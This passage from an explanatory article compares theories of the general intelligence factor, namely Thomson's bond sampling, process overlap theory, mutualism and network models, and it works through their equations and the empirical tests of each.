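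Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, then showed how to fit the model to real data and estimate each person's mental capacity, which is analogous but not equivalent to g. They also corrected Spearman's mistaken objection that sampling left no room for people to differ in ability, since the model allows people to have different numbers of bonds. In an extended version, the brain makes several "passes" through the test items. This version adds further characteristics of the items rather than the further dimensions of ability that Spearman's approach would add.

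The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, demonstrated the same point by simulation. He made up eleven tests, as many as the WAIS-R has. Each test used a random number of abilities from a shared pool of 500, plus up to 500 more that no other test used. The 2,766 abilities were all independent of one another. He then generated scores for 1,000 simulated people. A single factor accounted for 47.8% of the variance, with loadings from .42 to .96, and by a standard statistical check, one factor was enough to explain the correlations. Only three abilities contributed to all eleven tests. The factor in this first run was stronger than average. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean share of variance it accounted for was 29%.

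Shalizi compares using factor analysis to find causes to reading a stopped clock, which may show the right time but provides no evidence of it. He applies the same reasoning to heritability. If genes account for half of the variation in each independent ability, then test scores, which are sums of abilities, will be heritable, and so will any g calculated from them. In 2001 Britt Anderson proposed a genetic version of sampling, in which two tests correlate because they depend on some of the same genes. This overlap is one possible source of the general genetic factor in DNA data.

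The title of Shalizi's essay overstates his argument, since he accepts that a single dimension might underlie almost all human mental performance. He also doesn't regard his model as a serious picture of thought. Unlike real test batteries, his simulated tests pass the check for a single factor. Thomson's clusters would correct this mismatch, but each cluster is an extra assumption that needs justification.

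In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggested that geometry might distinguish the theories where correlations cannot. Each person's expected scores can be plotted as a point, with one axis for each test. The points lie on a straight line if one factor determines everyone's expected scores, but can lie anywhere if there are more independent abilities than tests. This would work only if the specific part of each score were random error. Spearman also allowed for lasting specific abilities, which would scatter people away from the line just as bonds do.

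### Whether the bonds are g in pieces

Tredoux argues that Thomson only appeared to do without general ability. Any bond could in principle contribute to any test, so in his view each bond is a small piece of general ability, and the pool is general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces". He also regards richness, p, as a loading under another name. Strictly, p is the square of a loading, but his point holds because the square roots of the richness values take the place in Thomson's formula that loadings have in Spearman's. Thomson had claimed that the laws of probability alone would make tetrad differences tend towards zero. Tredoux replies that chance plays no part in the expected correlations, which depend only on the richness values that Thomson put in.

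Tredoux is right about richness. Both models have one adjustable number for each test, which the analyst chooses to fit the data. Thomson could not explain why vocabulary is richer than digit span, just as Spearman could not explain why it has a higher loading. Tredoux is also right that chance is not enough to produce a positive manifold. If verbal tests could draw only on one half of the pool and spatial tests only on the other, the two kinds of test would not correlate, even if each test sampled its bonds at random. Thomson therefore had to assume that tests of every kind draw on the same pool.

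A bond that any test might have used need not be a piece of general ability, because not every test does use it. In the three-dice example, each die affects two tests and has no effect on the other, so it is a small group factor. The bonds are also independent, so two people can have the same total, which is only an index of the bonds, while being strong in quite different ones. If g were a single cause, raising it would raise every score, but strengthening one bond would help only with the tests that use it. As Tredoux says, Thomson assumed that the pool of bonds is general, but that does not make the pool a single cause.

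Cyril Burt had made a similar objection in 1940. He gave the example of a bushel of wheat, which is the same amount whether people describe it as one substance or as a vast number of separate grains. Deary and his co-authors agree in *Getting Spearman off the skyhook* that Thomson's mature theory might have been another way of stating Spearman's. But the two theories differ on what would happen if someone changed a few of the small processes.

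Thomson wavered in his view of g. In his 1947 obituary of Spearman, he wrote that there was probably a general factor of intelligence. In the 1950 edition of his book, he conceded that g might come to have "a very real existence", in the sense of being useful and influential in people's lives. According to Tredoux, the 1951 edition omitted this and other concessions.

Tredoux's other main objection is that Thomson never explained how a mind would use its bonds. A hard problem usually has steps that depend on one another, so adding more bonds would not solve it unless something coordinated them. This does not affect Thomson's calculation, which concerns only the correlations between scores. But without such an explanation, bonds are not an account of thinking, and nobody can identify them by watching a person solve a problem.

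### Narrow tests with high loadings

If a test's g loading depends on how many bonds it uses, simple tests should have low loadings. Eysenck (1987), in *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"*, argued that some simple tests have high loadings. His best example came from Robert Thorndike's reanalysis of tests for selecting American aircrew. Thorndike placed each of 17 tests in six different sets of eight others and calculated its g loading each time. A test of how fast people could discriminate between signals had loadings from .52 to .61. Its average of .58 was the second highest among the selection tests, above reading comprehension, general information and arithmetic reasoning. Eysenck also cited correlations above .60 between short reaction-time tests and Wechsler IQ, about twice the typical figure Detterman gives for measures of speed.

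On Thomson's theory, a loading of .58 means that the test uses 34% of all the bonds in the mind. It is hard to believe that a quick discrimination task uses a third of them, or more of them than arithmetic does. Eysenck considered the result "fairly decisive".

Shalizi's version of the model answers part of this objection. When some abilities belong to only one test, a test's expected loading is the number of shared abilities it uses divided by √(500 × the total number it uses), where 500 is the size of the shared pool. A narrow test with 200 shared abilities and none of its own would load .63, while a broad test with 300 shared abilities and 400 of its own would load only .51. A test of general information might be like the broad test, because it requires many facts that no other test does. A narrow test can therefore load higher than a broad one, but its high loading is still a problem,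 because even a test with no abilities of its own would have to use a third of the shared pool to load .58.

According to Tredoux, Jensen complained that the theory is too vague to be directly falsifiable. Nobody can count the bonds in a reaction-time test, so a defender can always suppose that the test uses more bonds than it seems to. This vagueness protects the theory from Eysenck's evidence but also makes any success less impressive.

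Kovacs and Conway discuss two further objections. First, brain injuries can damage one ability and spare others, which would be unexpected if tests drew on a random pool of bonds. Second, some correlations are larger or smaller than this view predicts. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to require nearly the same processes but correlate only modestly, while searching a display and searching one's memory seem unrelated but correlate highly. All these objections apply to a pool of equally important bonds from which each test draws at random. They are weaker if a few kinds of process matter much more than the rest.

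### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway proposed a sampling theory of this sort, which they call process overlap theory. It distinguishes domain-specific processes, which deal with one kind of material, such as words or shapes, and are needed only for certain tests, from executive processes, which control attention. Executive processes keep a goal in mind, update working memory and suppress tempting but wrong responses. Most tests use some of them, though no single one has to appear in every test. According to the theory, tests from different domains correlate because the executive processes they use overlap.

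One of their examples is a number series that begins 2, 4, 8, where the choices for the next number are 9, 12, 14 and 20. The obvious continuation, 16, is not a choice. To reach the answer, 14, a person has to discard the doubling rule and notice that the gaps are 2, 4 and 6. Much of the difficulty of this apparent arithmetic question lies in suppressing the first idea. Matrix tests, made of shapes, can require the same suppression, which would explain why they correlate strongly with number series tests.

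The main evidence comes from research on working memory. In a simple span test, people repeat a list. A complex span test adds another task between the items, such as reading sentences aloud while remembering the last word of each. Michael Kane and colleagues found in 2004 that verbal and spatial complex span tests correlated with each other about as highly as simple span tests do within one domain. The added demand on attention seems to make the scores more general. It would also explain the digit-span puzzle, because repeating digits forwards mostly requires storage, while reversing them also requires executive control.

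John Duncan's experiments on what he called goal neglect provide further evidence. People watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one of them, until a sign showed which stream to follow next. Some ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a test of fluid reasoning did this, but it was rare among those who scored above average. The neglect disappeared when people received feedback after each trial. These people had understood the task but did not keep the goal active while doing it.

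### How a weak executive process limits every test

Thomson's bonds add up, so a person who lacks some can make up for it with others. Kovacs and Conway allow this within a domain but not between domains. Their formula for the chance that a person answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_D

with one term for each of the D domains that the item involves. Each term has the form

P = e^S / (1 + e^S), where S = Σ a(θ − b)

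The sum runs over the processes in that domain. θ is the person's level on a process, b is the difficulty of the item in that domain, and a measures how sharply the item separates people of different levels. Suppose a is 1, b is 0, and someone has levels of +2 and −1 on two processes. If both processes belong to the same domain, S is 1 and the chance of success is .73. If they belong to different domains, the chances for the two domains are .88 and .27, and the chance of success on the item is their product, .24.

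The next table shows the results when the executive domain is the weak one. Each item requires an executive stage and either a verbal or a spatial stage.

| | Executive stage | Verbal stage | Spatial stage | Verbal item | Spatial item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | .95 | .90 | .60 | .86 | .57 |
| Person B | .30 | .90 | .60 | .27 | .18 |
| Person C | .30 | .99 | .99 | .30 | .30 |

A and B have the same verbal and spatial abilities, but B fails most verbal and spatial items. C has almost perfect verbal and spatial abilities but still cannot score above .30. An outstanding vocabulary or spatial ability hardly shows in the scores of someone who keeps losing track of the task. Kovacs and Conway call this a bottleneck.

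The table simplifies the theory by giving each person one executive score that affects every item. Such a score would itself be a general cause, much like the one defenders of g are looking for. To avoid this, the theory needs several executive processes that vary separately, with different tests drawing on different combinations. Some evidence supports this, since tests of executive functions often correlate only weakly with one another. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook* replies that a bottleneck also fits a single general limit. It cites Mike Anderson's theory of a basic processing mechanism, which it compares to a cassette player because a damaged player spoils every tape, however good the recording.

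### Fluid reasoning and weaker correlations at high ability

Process overlap theory offers a reason why fluid reasoning and g are almost impossible to separate statistically. A good reasoning test depends little on any particular material, so differences in its scores mostly reflect executive processes. In a broad battery, the verbal, spatial and other specific differences largely cancel out, so the general factor also mostly reflects executive processes. Kovacs and Conway still distinguish fluid reasoning from g, because in their view only fluid reasoning is an ability people use.

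The high g loading of vocabulary is a problem for this explanation. Recalling what a word means seems to require much less executive control than solving a matrix puzzle, yet vocabulary had the higher loading in the batteries that Johnson and colleagues analysed. Executive processes might matter more when people learn words than when they take the test. But that would be a theory about development, and the formula covers only what happens while people are answering.

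The theory also explains why tests seem to correlate less strongly among people of higher ability, a pattern Spearman reported in 1927. Suppose people's chances of passing the executive, verbal and spatial stages vary independently, each with a standard deviation of .15, and the verbal and spatial chances average .70. In a group whose executive chances average .50, success rates on verbal and spatial items correlate about .64. If the executive average is .80, the correlation falls to about .43. When most people get past the executive stage, their remaining errors depend more on separate verbal and spatial abilities. In Thomson's model, a higher average level would not change the correlations.

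A similar pattern appears in reaction times. A person's slowest responses predict g better than their fastest do, and in one study the correlation was almost twice as large. Kovacs and Conway attribute the slowest responses to lapses of attention.

Deary and his co-authors say that both effects are small, "if they actually exist". A 2017 meta-analysis by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling did find lower correlations at higher ability, but Aja Murray and colleagues had shown in 2013 that a test with too few hard or easy items can produce this pattern artificially. This effect is probably real, but too small and too sensitive to the choice of tests to be strong evidence for any theory.

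### Tests of the theory

The same critics tested two of the theory's claims, using data from the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936, a group of Scots born in that year. The frontal lobes support many executive processes. If weakness in these processes makes tests correlate more strongly, the general factor should be larger among people whose frontal lobes have shrunk more with age. The researchers had brain scans and scores on 13 tests for 681 people, whose average age was nearly 73. According to *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, the common factor accounted for 52.7% of the variance at the highest level of shrinkage and 29.1% at the lowest. The difference is large and in the direction the theory predicts, but it was not statistically significant because the estimate was so uncertain. The critics add that people with smaller frontal lobes probably have lower ability in general, so the result might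 be only another case of weaker correlations at high ability.

They also tested the claim that fluid reasoning has a consistent location in the brain while g does not. They estimated g from five tests and fluid reasoning from four different ones, then compared how strongly each was related to the size of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes. The results were nearly identical. This counts against the claim, but the test had little chance of finding a difference, because the estimates of g and fluid reasoning correlated .98, and two scores that similar are unlikely to relate very differently to anything else.

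Kovacs and Conway had also predicted in print that verbal and spatial working-memory tests would correlate less strongly among people of higher ability. In 2019, they and Dylan Molenaar reported this pattern in a large set of complex span scores. The finding supports the prediction but does not show how many executive processes there are.

Troche and colleagues tested the idea of overlap more directly in 2021, reanalysing data from 228 people. If different executive processes link different tests, each process should account for its own part of the positive manifold. The data included measures of selective attention, sustained attention and the speed of simple decisions. What these measures had in common helped to explain the correlations between intelligence tests, but none of them made a separate contribution. This fits a single general influence better than a set of overlapping ones. The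 researchers allowed that other executive processes might give a different result. That possibility is hard to rule out because the theory does not list the executive processes that each test requires. Deary and his co-authors complained that its main diagram shows them only as indistinguishable black dots.

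## The view that abilities strengthen one another during development

Mutualism holds that abilities correlate because each one helps the others grow during childhood. A child with a good memory learns words faster, and a larger vocabulary later makes it easier to follow an explanation or remember instructions. Adults who were strong in one ability would therefore tend to be strong in the rest, even if the abilities started out unrelated and used entirely separate processes. In sampling theories, by contrast, two tests correlate because people use some of the same processes while taking them.

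*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) introduced the theory with an analogy from ecology. Suppose biologists study several small lakes and find that the lakes with the best water also have the most fish and the greatest variety of plants. A factor analysis of these measurements would yield a general factor for lakes. This factor might reflect a single cause, but it could also arise because the parts of a lake affect one another. Plants help keep the water clear, for example, and clear water lets light reach the plants. The analogy is not exact, since species also compete, and van der Maas and colleagues concede that real lakes would not show a simple positive manifold.

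### The growth equation

The model adapts the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to describe interacting populations. Mental processes such as memory and reasoning take the place of species. If there are W processes, the level of process i, written x_i, changes over time according to

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

where the sum runs over all the other processes j. The left side is the speed at which process i is growing at a given moment.

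The first term on the right describes how a process grows without help from the others, at a rate set by a_i. Multiplying by x_i makes growth slow at first and faster as the process develops. The bracket shrinks towards zero as x_i approaches K_i, the limit for that process, so the level follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out at K_i. Van der Maas and colleagues think of these limits mainly as biological constraints, such as the size and speed of the neural system that a process depends on.

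The second term adds the help from other processes. M_ij is how strongly process j helps process i, and the equation multiplies it by the current level of j, so a well-developed memory helps more than a poor one. Positive values make each process grow past its own limit, which is where it would stop if every M_ij were zero.

People differ in their starting levels, growth rates and limits, but the model assumes that the helping effects in M are the same for everyone. In a 2017 paper, van der Maas and colleagues called the model "overly simplistic", partly because M probably differs between people and their processes do not all start growing at the same time. In the original simulations, the main result held even when the effects varied from person to person.

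### How helping effects produce correlations

Growth stops when the right side of the equation equals zero. Dividing by a_i x_i and multiplying by K_i then gives

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

The final level of a process is its own limit plus the help it receives. For all the processes together, this becomes x = K + Mx, or

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

where x is the list of final levels, K the list of limits, M the table of helping effects and I the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The growth rates and starting levels have disappeared, so they affect how a person develops but not where development ends.

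Take two processes, memory and vocabulary, that help each other with strength c. Their final levels are

memory = (K₁ + cK₂) / (1 − c²)

vocabulary = (K₂ + cK₁) / (1 − c²)

If c is .2 and both limits are 10, both processes end at 12.5. For someone whose memory limit is 12 instead, memory ends at 14.6 and vocabulary also rises, to 12.9. Each final level depends on both limits, so the levels correlate even if the limits do not. When the limits are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, each numerator has a variance of 1 + c² and the two have a covariance of 2c. The correlation is therefore

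r = 2c / (1 + c²) = .4 / 1.04 = .38

With more processes, much weaker effects are enough. Suppose there are sixteen, and each improves every other with a strength of only .05. Solving the equation gives each process a final level proportional to 1.2 times its own limit plus .2 times each of the other fifteen limits. This sum has a variance of 1.2² + 15 × .2² = 2.04, and any two such sums have a covariance of 2 × 1.2 × .2 + 14 × .2² = 1.04. Every pair of processes therefore correlates at 1.04/2.04, or about .51. With only two processes, effects of .05 would produce a correlation of only .10. The larger system produces higher correlations because fifteen others improve each process, and because they also do so indirectly, as when memory improves vocabulary and vocabulary then improves reasoning.

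Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with these values and found correlations close to .5. A single factor fitted these correlations well and accounted for about 51% of the variance, although no single property of the simulated people caused it. As with Thomson's bonds, two people can reach the same overall level with quite different strengths. The same group's 2014 comment, *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, therefore treats g as an index. But a one-factor model in which every test loads .71 on g implies exactly the same correlations, so researchers cannot tell which model is right from scores on a single occasion.

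If the helping effects were too strong, each gain would set off larger gains elsewhere and growth would never stop, a situation the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction". The levels settle only if all the eigenvalues of M are smaller than 1 in absolute value. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a particular pattern of values.) When all the effects are equal, the total help each process receives, (W − 1)c, must be below 1. With sixteen processes, c must therefore be below about .067. An effect of .05 is weak for a single pair, but it is three quarters of that maximum.

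### What else the model explains

Equal effects produce a single factor, but real batteries also have group factors. Van der Maas and colleagues reproduced group factors by dividing the sixteen processes into four groups of four, with effects of .08 within groups and .02 between them. The equilibrium formula then gives correlations of about .25 within groups and about .13 between them. A hierarchical model with four group factors and g fitted the simulated scores well. The positive manifold also remained when they made the effects unequal and about a fifth of them negative. Negative effects are plausible because someone who spends years becoming expert at chess has less time for other skills.

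The model also fits Nancy Bayley's 1949 finding that test scores from the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18. In the model, early levels depend on starting points and growth rates, which do not influence final levels. The finding does not favour mutualism over g, however. When van der Maas and colleagues removed the helping effects from the model and gave people correlated limits instead, as a common cause would, early scores again predicted adult scores poorly and later ones predicted them well.

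Heritability increases during childhood, and the model can reproduce this if genes act mainly on the limits, because genetic differences then matter little at first and more as people approach their final levels. Mutualism itself does not imply that genes act this way. The model can explain Jensen's finding that subtests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable only if the genetic influences on different limits have small positive correlations of up to about .09. Van der Maas and colleagues admit that correlated limits undermine the idea of the model, because they bring back a little of the common cause it was meant to replace.

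Mutualism can more easily explain the evidence from narrow tests that Eysenck used against Thomson. Quick reactions might help a child develop reasoning without being used to solve reasoning problems later. Short-term memory is essential when people learn a skill but may no longer matter once the skill has become automatic. Two abilities can therefore correlate highly without currently overlapping, and an injury could damage one but spare the other. If each test measured only one process, the correlations would vanish under sampling theory but remain under mutualism.

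High g loadings are harder to interpret on this view. The process with the highest loading was the one that most strengthened the others in one simulation, and the one most strengthened by them in another. Vocabulary could therefore have a high loading because it strengthens other abilities or because they strengthen it.

The theory does not identify the basic processes or measure the effects between them. Sixteen processes have 240 possible effects on one another but only 120 correlations, so a researcher who could choose every effect freely could fit almost any data. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest using experiments to decide which effects to include. They also say that the best way to refute the theory would be to find a variable that correlated perfectly with g, and that a strong general factor in infancy would be a problem for it.

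### Whether g appears too early

If abilities start out unrelated and gradually strengthen one another, g should account for more of the variance as children grow. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, Gignac (2014) compared the strength of g across ages 2.5 to 90 in 5,200 people. The strength of g rose only slightly between 2.5 and about 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in how many subtests the age groups had taken. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, though he stressed his study's limitations.

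A defender of mutualism can reply that most of the strengthening happens before the age of 2.5. Susan Rose and colleagues tested infants at 7 and 12 months and found much lower correlations than researchers usually find in older children. This fits the reply, although infant tests measure rather different things. Van der Maas and colleagues also showed in 2006 that raising every effect from .05 to .065 makes g reach its full strength very early, before the average level of the processes has begun to rise.

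That solution makes the processes correlate far more strongly than real abilities do, even after correction for measurement error. An effect of .065 is so close to the point where growth never stops that, by the equilibrium formula, all sixteen processes end up at around forty times their limits and correlate at about .99. A less uniform set of effects might produce both an early g and moderate correlations, but the simulation with .065 does not show this, and Gignac's result remains a serious difficulty for the simplest version of the model.

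In 2016 Gignac raised a different objection. He argued that mutual help was very unlikely to produce a pattern so neat that a single g accounted for all the correlations between group factors. Some positive correlations should remain after accounting for g, but he did not find them in several data sets. Van der Maas and Kan (2016) used simulations in *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"* to reply that his main premise was incorrect. The earlier example with four groups illustrates how mutualism can leave no such correlations, since a model with g fitted those scores well. However, the effects between its groups were all equal, which is the kind of neatness that Gignac found unlikely. The reply also does not answer his earlier point about young children.

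### Following the same people over time

Repeated testing offers a more direct check, because people who are ahead in one ability should go on to gain more in another. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, looked for this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, who took a vocabulary test and a matrix reasoning test. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took the tests again. The researchers used a latent change score model, which treats the gain between two occasions as a variable to be explained:

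gain in reasoning = β × earlier reasoning + γ × earlier vocabulary + remainder

A matching equation describes gains in vocabulary. The self-feedback, β, is usually negative, because people who score high have less room to improve and because unusually high scores tend to fall on a second test. The coupling, γ, measures how much one ability predicts gains in the other among people with the same starting score, so it resembles an entry in M.

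The researchers compared mutualism with a g model and with Cattell's investment theory, in which people use reasoning to acquire knowledge. In the table, χ² measures how far each model's predictions are from the data.

| Model | Source of change | χ² | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | General ability changes and both scores follow | 30.1 | 3 |
| Investment | Reasoning increases gains in vocabulary | 26.3 | 3 |
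| Mutualism | Each ability increases gains in the other | 0.1 | 2 |

The mutualism model fitted far better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. The couplings were modest. Earlier vocabulary had a standardised effect of .20 on gains in reasoning, and earlier reasoning had an effect of .14 on gains in vocabulary, which Kievit and colleagues equate with about 4% and 2% of the variance in gains. There was also little growth to explain at these ages, as average reasoning scores rose only from 29.0 to 29.6 between the two occasions. Two tests provide limited information for estimating g, which put the g model at a disadvantage. Kievit and colleagues thought both explanations were most likely partly right, with mutualism amplifying differences already present in early childhood.

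They also predicted that younger children would show stronger coupling and weaker self-feedback, because their abilities are changing faster. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) tested this with data that Kievit received only after a journal had accepted the first paper. The 227 children took the same two tests at about ages 6, 7 and 8. Mutualism again fitted better than the g and investment models, and every estimate differed in the predicted direction.

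| Standardised effect | Ages 14–25 | Ages 6–7 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary on gains in reasoning | .20 | .33 | .45 |
| Reasoning on gains in vocabulary | .14 | .22 | .28 |
| Reasoning on its own gains | −.60 | −.27 | −.39 |
| Vocabulary on its own gains | −.36 | −.19 | −.23 |

The increase in the effect of vocabulary on reasoning was statistically significant, but the increase in the effect of reasoning on vocabulary was not. To test whether the mutualism model had done better merely because it was more flexible, Kievit and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial data sets from a g model. Their method correctly selected the g model for 999 of them. They also cited a study of arithmetic that found mutual coupling between counting and addition, and between multiplication and division.

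### Whether the coupling is a statistical artefact

Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, argued that the couplings in the 2017 data could come from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose two people get the same reasoning score, but one has a larger vocabulary. Because the two abilities correlate, that person is probably the better reasoner and scored below their usual level. They will tend to score higher next time, even if neither person has improved. Since γ compares people with the same starting score, it can show a coupling where there is no growth.

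In simulations with no true change, Sorjonen and colleagues found that such spurious effects were common, even with reliable measures. When they reanalysed the 2017 data without holding the starting score constant, the effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning fell from .203 to −.022, so people with larger vocabularies gained no more in reasoning than anyone else. The two tests correlated .374 at the start, and the self-feedback for reasoning was −.602, so the overall association is .203 − .374 × .602 = −.022.

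This undermines the evidence from the older group but does not refute mutualism. In the growth equation, a process slows as it nears its limit. People with large vocabularies tend to have well-developed reasoning already, so their reasoning may grow more slowly, which could cancel out a real benefit from vocabulary. Holding the starting score constant would reveal that benefit if the tests were perfect, but when scores contain measurement error, it also introduces regression to the mean.

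The same calculation gives more support to the children's results. Between the ages of 6 and 7, the effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning was .33 and the self-feedback was −.27. Since the two tests cannot correlate above 1, the overall association between vocabulary and gains in reasoning must be at least .06, and if the tests correlated .4 it would be about .22. The model therefore implies that children with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning. They might have gained more because vocabulary helped them, or because some children learn everything faster. The g model that Kievit and colleagues tested does not fit the data well, but a common cause could take other forms, and data from only two tests cannot distinguish many of them.

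More recent evidence has a similar problem. Petrova (2026), in *Longitudinal study links associative learning gains to later improvements in fluid intelligence*, reported on research by Ren and colleagues, who followed primary-school children over three years. Ren and colleagues concluded that fluid reasoning and associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information, reinforce each other. They used a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which separates out each child's usual level on each ability, then estimates whether a child who is above their usual level on one ability tends to be above their usual level on the other at the next test.

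Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, challenged the conclusion. They requested the data from the 160 Chinese children but received no reply, so they simulated scores with the same correlations, which are all these models need. The original type of model gave an effect of .29 from associative learning to later reasoning, but the effect in the other direction was .13 and not statistically significant. A latent change score model that did not hold the starting score constant found almost no effect in either direction. Two models with the time order reversed gave positive effects, although a real influence should have made them negative. A fifth model, with stable abilities and temporary conditions that affected both tests on the same day, fitted well without any influence of one ability on the other.

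All five models fitted the simulated scores well, so the correlations among the 160 children's scores cannot show which model is right. Sorjonen and colleagues call the mutual effects inconclusive but do not claim they are absent. Experiments can avoid much of this ambiguity by improving one ability in a randomly chosen group. Gilbert and Kim (2026) analysed one such trial in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*. A reading programme for children in the first three grades also raised their mathematics scores.

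## The view that intelligence is a network

Mutualism already treats intelligence as a network in which each ability affects the others. Psychologists now use "network model" to mean two things, which *Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) distinguishes. A network theory is a proposed explanation of how minds develop so that test scores correlate. Network analysis is a statistical method for finding patterns in the scores, and researchers can use it without accepting the theory.

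### How facts and skills become wired together

*The Wiring of Intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a mind is a network of facts and procedures that grows as a person learns. Its example is Cornelius, a six-year-old who has just started addition. He knows that 7 + 7 = 14 only because he heard it from his older brother, so this fact isn't linked to anything else. He works out 2 + 2 and 2 + 3 on his fingers, so both sums are linked to his counting. He also gets a group of harder sums wrong because of a single mistaken rule, so these sums are linked to one another.

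The mathematics comes from a model in physics that Cees Fortuin and Pieter Kasteleyn published in 1972. Each fact or procedure is a node, which a person either has or has not mastered, and any two nodes may have a link between them. A number θ, between 0 and 1, sets how readily links form. Each pair of nodes then has a weight:

| Pair of nodes | Weight |
|---|---|
| Linked, and both mastered or both unmastered | θ |
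| Linked, with one mastered and one unmastered | 0 |
| Not linked | 1 − θ |

The probability of a whole network is the product of the weights of all its pairs, divided by the sum of these products over all possible networks. A link can never join a mastered node to an unmastered one, because such a pair would have a weight of zero.

With two nodes and θ = .5, there are six possible networks, all equally likely. Two have a link between the nodes, which are then either both mastered or both unmastered, and the other four have no link. The nodes match in four of the six networks and differ in two, so their correlation across people is 4/6 − 2/6 = .33.

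In a larger network, two nodes always match if a chain of links connects them, and otherwise match half the time, by chance. Their correlation therefore equals the probability that a chain connects them, which is above zero whenever θ is. Adding a third node to the example raises the correlation between the first two from .33 to .43, because the third can connect them indirectly. A person's test score is the number of nodes they have mastered among those the test covers, so scores on different tests also correlate positively.

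To produce a hierarchy, Savi and colleagues made links more likely within a domain, such as mathematics, than between domains. They simulated 1,000 people, each with 96 nodes in four domains, and set θ to .07 within domains and .005 between them. All the correlations were positive, and they were higher within domains than between them, as in real test batteries. The simulation also included a slight bias towards mastery, and this bias accumulates in large clusters. An isolated node had a 51.5% chance of being mastered, but a cluster of 50 connected nodes had a 95% chance.

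The positive manifold in this model depends on the rule about links. The rule is reasonable for sums that a child solves by the same method, but less so for knowledge in general. A pupil can know every addition fact needed for a long multiplication and still get the multiplication wrong. Savi and colleagues (2021) call the rule a strict assumption and expect learners to resolve such mismatches over time by rewiring their networks.

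### Why each person has a different network

In a one-factor model, the loadings are the same for everyone and people differ in their values of g. In the wiring model, the probabilities are the same for everyone, but people differ in which nodes they have mastered and which links they have. Savi and colleagues simulated one network with 25 of its 96 nodes mastered and another with 65 mastered but fewer links.

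These differences can arise without any difference in genes or upbringing. Savi and colleagues illustrate this with Pólya's urn, which starts with one white and one black marble. Someone draws a marble at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Early draws matter most because they change the odds of all later ones. Fifty urns that started this way settled at very different proportions of white. Similarly, an early success or misunderstanding could have lasting effects on what a child learns. The researchers also simulated 1,000 people who started with identical networks and nothing mastered. The gaps between them widened and then levelled off. The researchers conclude only that chance can add to the effects of genes and environments, not that genes and environments are unimportant.

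The theory is much less complete as an account of development. Studies of real children have found both widening and narrowing gaps. In simulated networks of more than about 100 nodes, people began to split into two groups, one that had mastered nearly everything and one that had mastered almost nothing. Intelligence test scores do not divide people in this way, though Savi and colleagues suggest that teaching, which corrects errors, would reduce the split. Adding nodes one at a time can also break the mathematical conditions that guarantee positive correlations, so the researchers had to add a procedure to repair the network as it grows. The model describes acquired knowledge and has no clear place for fluid reasoning, which many psychologists regard as closest to g.

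### Networks calculated from test scores

In network analysis, the nodes are whole tests. The links are usually partial correlations, meaning the correlations that remain between two tests after the analyst holds all the other tests constant. For three tests, the formula is

r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

where r₁₂.₃ is the link between tests 1 and 2 with test 3 held constant. Suppose the tests are vocabulary, reasoning and block design:

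| Pair of tests | Correlation | Link in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and reasoning | .60 | .54 |
| Reasoning and block design | .50 | .42 |
| Vocabulary and block design | .30 | 0 |

The last link is zero because .30 is exactly .60 × .50. Among people with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies do no better at block design. The network is therefore a chain with reasoning in the middle, and its two links account for all three correlations.

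A one-factor model fits the same table perfectly. Its loadings, calculated from the three correlations, are .60 for vocabulary, 1.00 for reasoning and .50 for block design. On this account, all three tests measure one general ability, and the reasoning test measures it without error. On the network account, the three abilities are separate, and vocabulary and block design are related only through reasoning. We cannot tell from the scores which account is right. The network's links also have no direction, so even if the chain is real, reasoning might improve the other two abilities or benefit from them.

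With more tests, a single factor produces a network in which every test has a link to every other. Holding the other tests constant does not hold the factor constant, because the tests measure it imperfectly. If ten tests all load .70 on one factor, each pair correlates .49, and each link is about .10. This makes small, positive links, a common finding, hard to interpret. In *Bridging Brain and Cognition*, Simpson-Kent, Fried and colleagues (2021) found mostly links of this kind among cognitive tests from 805 children and adolescents with learning difficulties. They point out that this is compatible with mutualism, but a common cause would produce the same pattern.

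Missing links are more informative, since a single factor does not predict them. But analysts commonly use the lasso, a method that penalises links and sets many weak ones to exactly zero. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, warn that such a zero does not show that the link is absent in the population, because there may have been too little data to detect it.

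### Which model fits better

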